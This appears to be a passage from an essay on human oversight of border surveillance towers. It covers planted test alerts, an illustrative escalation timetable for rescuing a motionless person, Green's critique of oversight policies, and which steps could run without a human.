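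A border agency could plant recordings of volunteers in the alert queue and remove each one as soon as the agent responds, before anybody sends a patrol. With 40 alerts an hour and 3 percent of them planted, an agent would see about ten planted alerts in an eight-hour shift and about 100 in ten shifts. The agency should also plant recordings of cows and empty scrub. The airport data recorded only hits and misses on planted threats, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have scored 100 percent.

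Planted alerts enter the queue after detection, so they test only the agent, not the tower. To test the whole chain, a person has to lie down in the desert in front of the tower and wait, with a rescue team standing by.

### A specification for a motionless person

The following specification is illustrative. No agency uses it, and a real one would need different time limits for different terrain and weather. The procedure begins when a person tracked by a tower stops walking. The software keeps the camera on the person's last known position and starts a timer.

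| Stage | Time limit | Responsible role | Default action if the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 minutes without movement | Technician on duty | The tower raises the alert even if the camera has lost the person |
| Alert | 1 minute | Technician on duty | The system repeats it by radio to the agent and supervisor |
| Review | 5 minutes | Reviewing agent | The alert goes to the shift supervisor |
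| Decision | 5 minutes | Shift supervisor | The system orders the nearest rescue team to go |
| Dispatch | 10 minutes | Rescue team leader | The order also goes to the next station and the local emergency service |
| Arrival | 60 minutes | Rescue coordinator | The coordinator's console requests a helicopter |
| Closure | No limit | Sector commander | The case stays open until somebody has found the person or searched the area |

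If neither the agent nor the supervisor responds, the order goes out 21 minutes after the person stopped moving. A team leaves by minute 31 and should arrive by minute 91. If the agent opens the alert at once and sees someone collapse, she can send the team herself and save up to ten minutes.

The specification deliberately departs from equal effort by requiring more of the agent to dismiss the alert than to send help, because a wrong dismissal is the worse error here. Before she closes the alert as a rock, she has to compare the picture with one of the same place an hour earlier, because a rock would have been there already. If she closes it as a person resting, the camera returns after 15 minutes, and the clock restarts if the person hasn't moved. Sending help requires neither step.

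The default order covers help only. It authorises the team to search, give water and first aid, and call an ambulance. Only an officer on the scene who has separate grounds can decide to detain the person or use force.

Such a plan can fail if the default order triggers too often. If each trip takes two hours, one team can make four in an eight-hour shift, and a fifth default order will wait like any other alert. A commander who calculates in advance that the default would trigger ten times a night has to add teams, send a drone to look first, or accept in writing that some alerts will get no response. She would also need to know how often walkers sit down for ten minutes, which a month of recordings from the existing towers could show.

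### Should the agency be using the system at all?

All these arrangements could still make a bad system look respectable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. He argues that most evidence shows people can't provide the oversight these documents require. The policies therefore allow governments to use flawed algorithms without fixing them, and shift the blame from leaders to front-line staff.

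One of Green's examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false face match. The police chief blamed poor work by investigators, although he had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Another is a 2016 judgment in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it changes no decisions, and that if it does change them, the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify its use.

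One proposal would require agencies to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. They would have to show in writing that the use crosses no red line, that the decision is suited to an algorithm, and that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. They would also have to test how people work with it, first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology.

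Green's factual claim may be somewhat too strong. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and point to operators who caught automated errors, as the Allegheny hotline workers often did. Green calls it an open question whether oversight can be improved, and he opposes simply removing the humans. But his main argument doesn't depend on the error rate. Even perfect reviewers would only make an unjust system run more accurately, and their success would make it harder to argue against using the system.

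Public approval protects people less at a border, because those the system affects most usually can't vote there. An elected body might well approve a tool that recommends detention for nearly everyone. Courts can partly remedy this. The EDPS sets out six principles from the legal scholar Johann Laux, who starts from distrust of both overseers and institutions. He also requires agencies to justify the system first, but adds other safeguards, including rotating reviewers and a right to challenge decisions in court.

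Prior justification also can't replace the person on shift. A well-tested tower will still mislabel someone eventually, and the council that approved it won't be watching. An agency should still have to decide whether to use a system before it designs the review screen. Under Green's order of work, the agency would have to test its reviewers in advance, so it would find out how many it needs before it bought the towers.

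### Which steps could run without a human?

Green accepts that some decisions can be mostly or wholly automatic. He considers how much individual discretion a decision needs and how far people can trust the algorithm. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he thinks too much human involvement could make the decision worse. When a decision needs a lot of discretion, humans should make it, with an algorithm involved only if it is trustworthy and rigorous research shows that it helps.

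Sending help fits the automatic category fairly well, because whether somebody is lying in the desert is a factual question and a supervisor can recall a team by radio. Detention, by contrast, requires a judgment about a particular person's circumstances, and releasing someone later doesn't give back the time. Force may be impossible to reverse. The weak point in the case for automatic rescue is trust in the algorithm, since no public figures show how often the towers mistake other things for people or fail to recognize a person.

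Conformal prediction could divide the work between software and people more finely. The software gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the set contains only "person", the system acts, and if it contains "person" and "animal", a human chooses between them. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people were more accurate on certain tasks when they chose only from such a set. The chosen probability holds on average over cases like those in the test data, so it might not hold in winter fog for a tower tested in summer.

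Canada and Australia explored a similar division, automating only favourable or neutral steps in visa processing, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute. Applicants don't need to appeal against an approval. But Chatham House warns that sorting applications can also do harm. If software approves the easy cases in a minute, everyone else waits for an official who sees only applications the software didn't approve, and who may begin to treat the lack of approval as a reason for suspicion.

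Automatic rescue carries a related risk. On much of the US border, the nearest rescuers are Border Patrol agents, who can also arrest the people they rescue. Even if the default order authorises only help, it sends an officer who can detain someone no human had chosen to pursue. People who know this may hide from the rescuers. Where a civilian ambulance crew is close enough, sending it first would avoid much of the problem.
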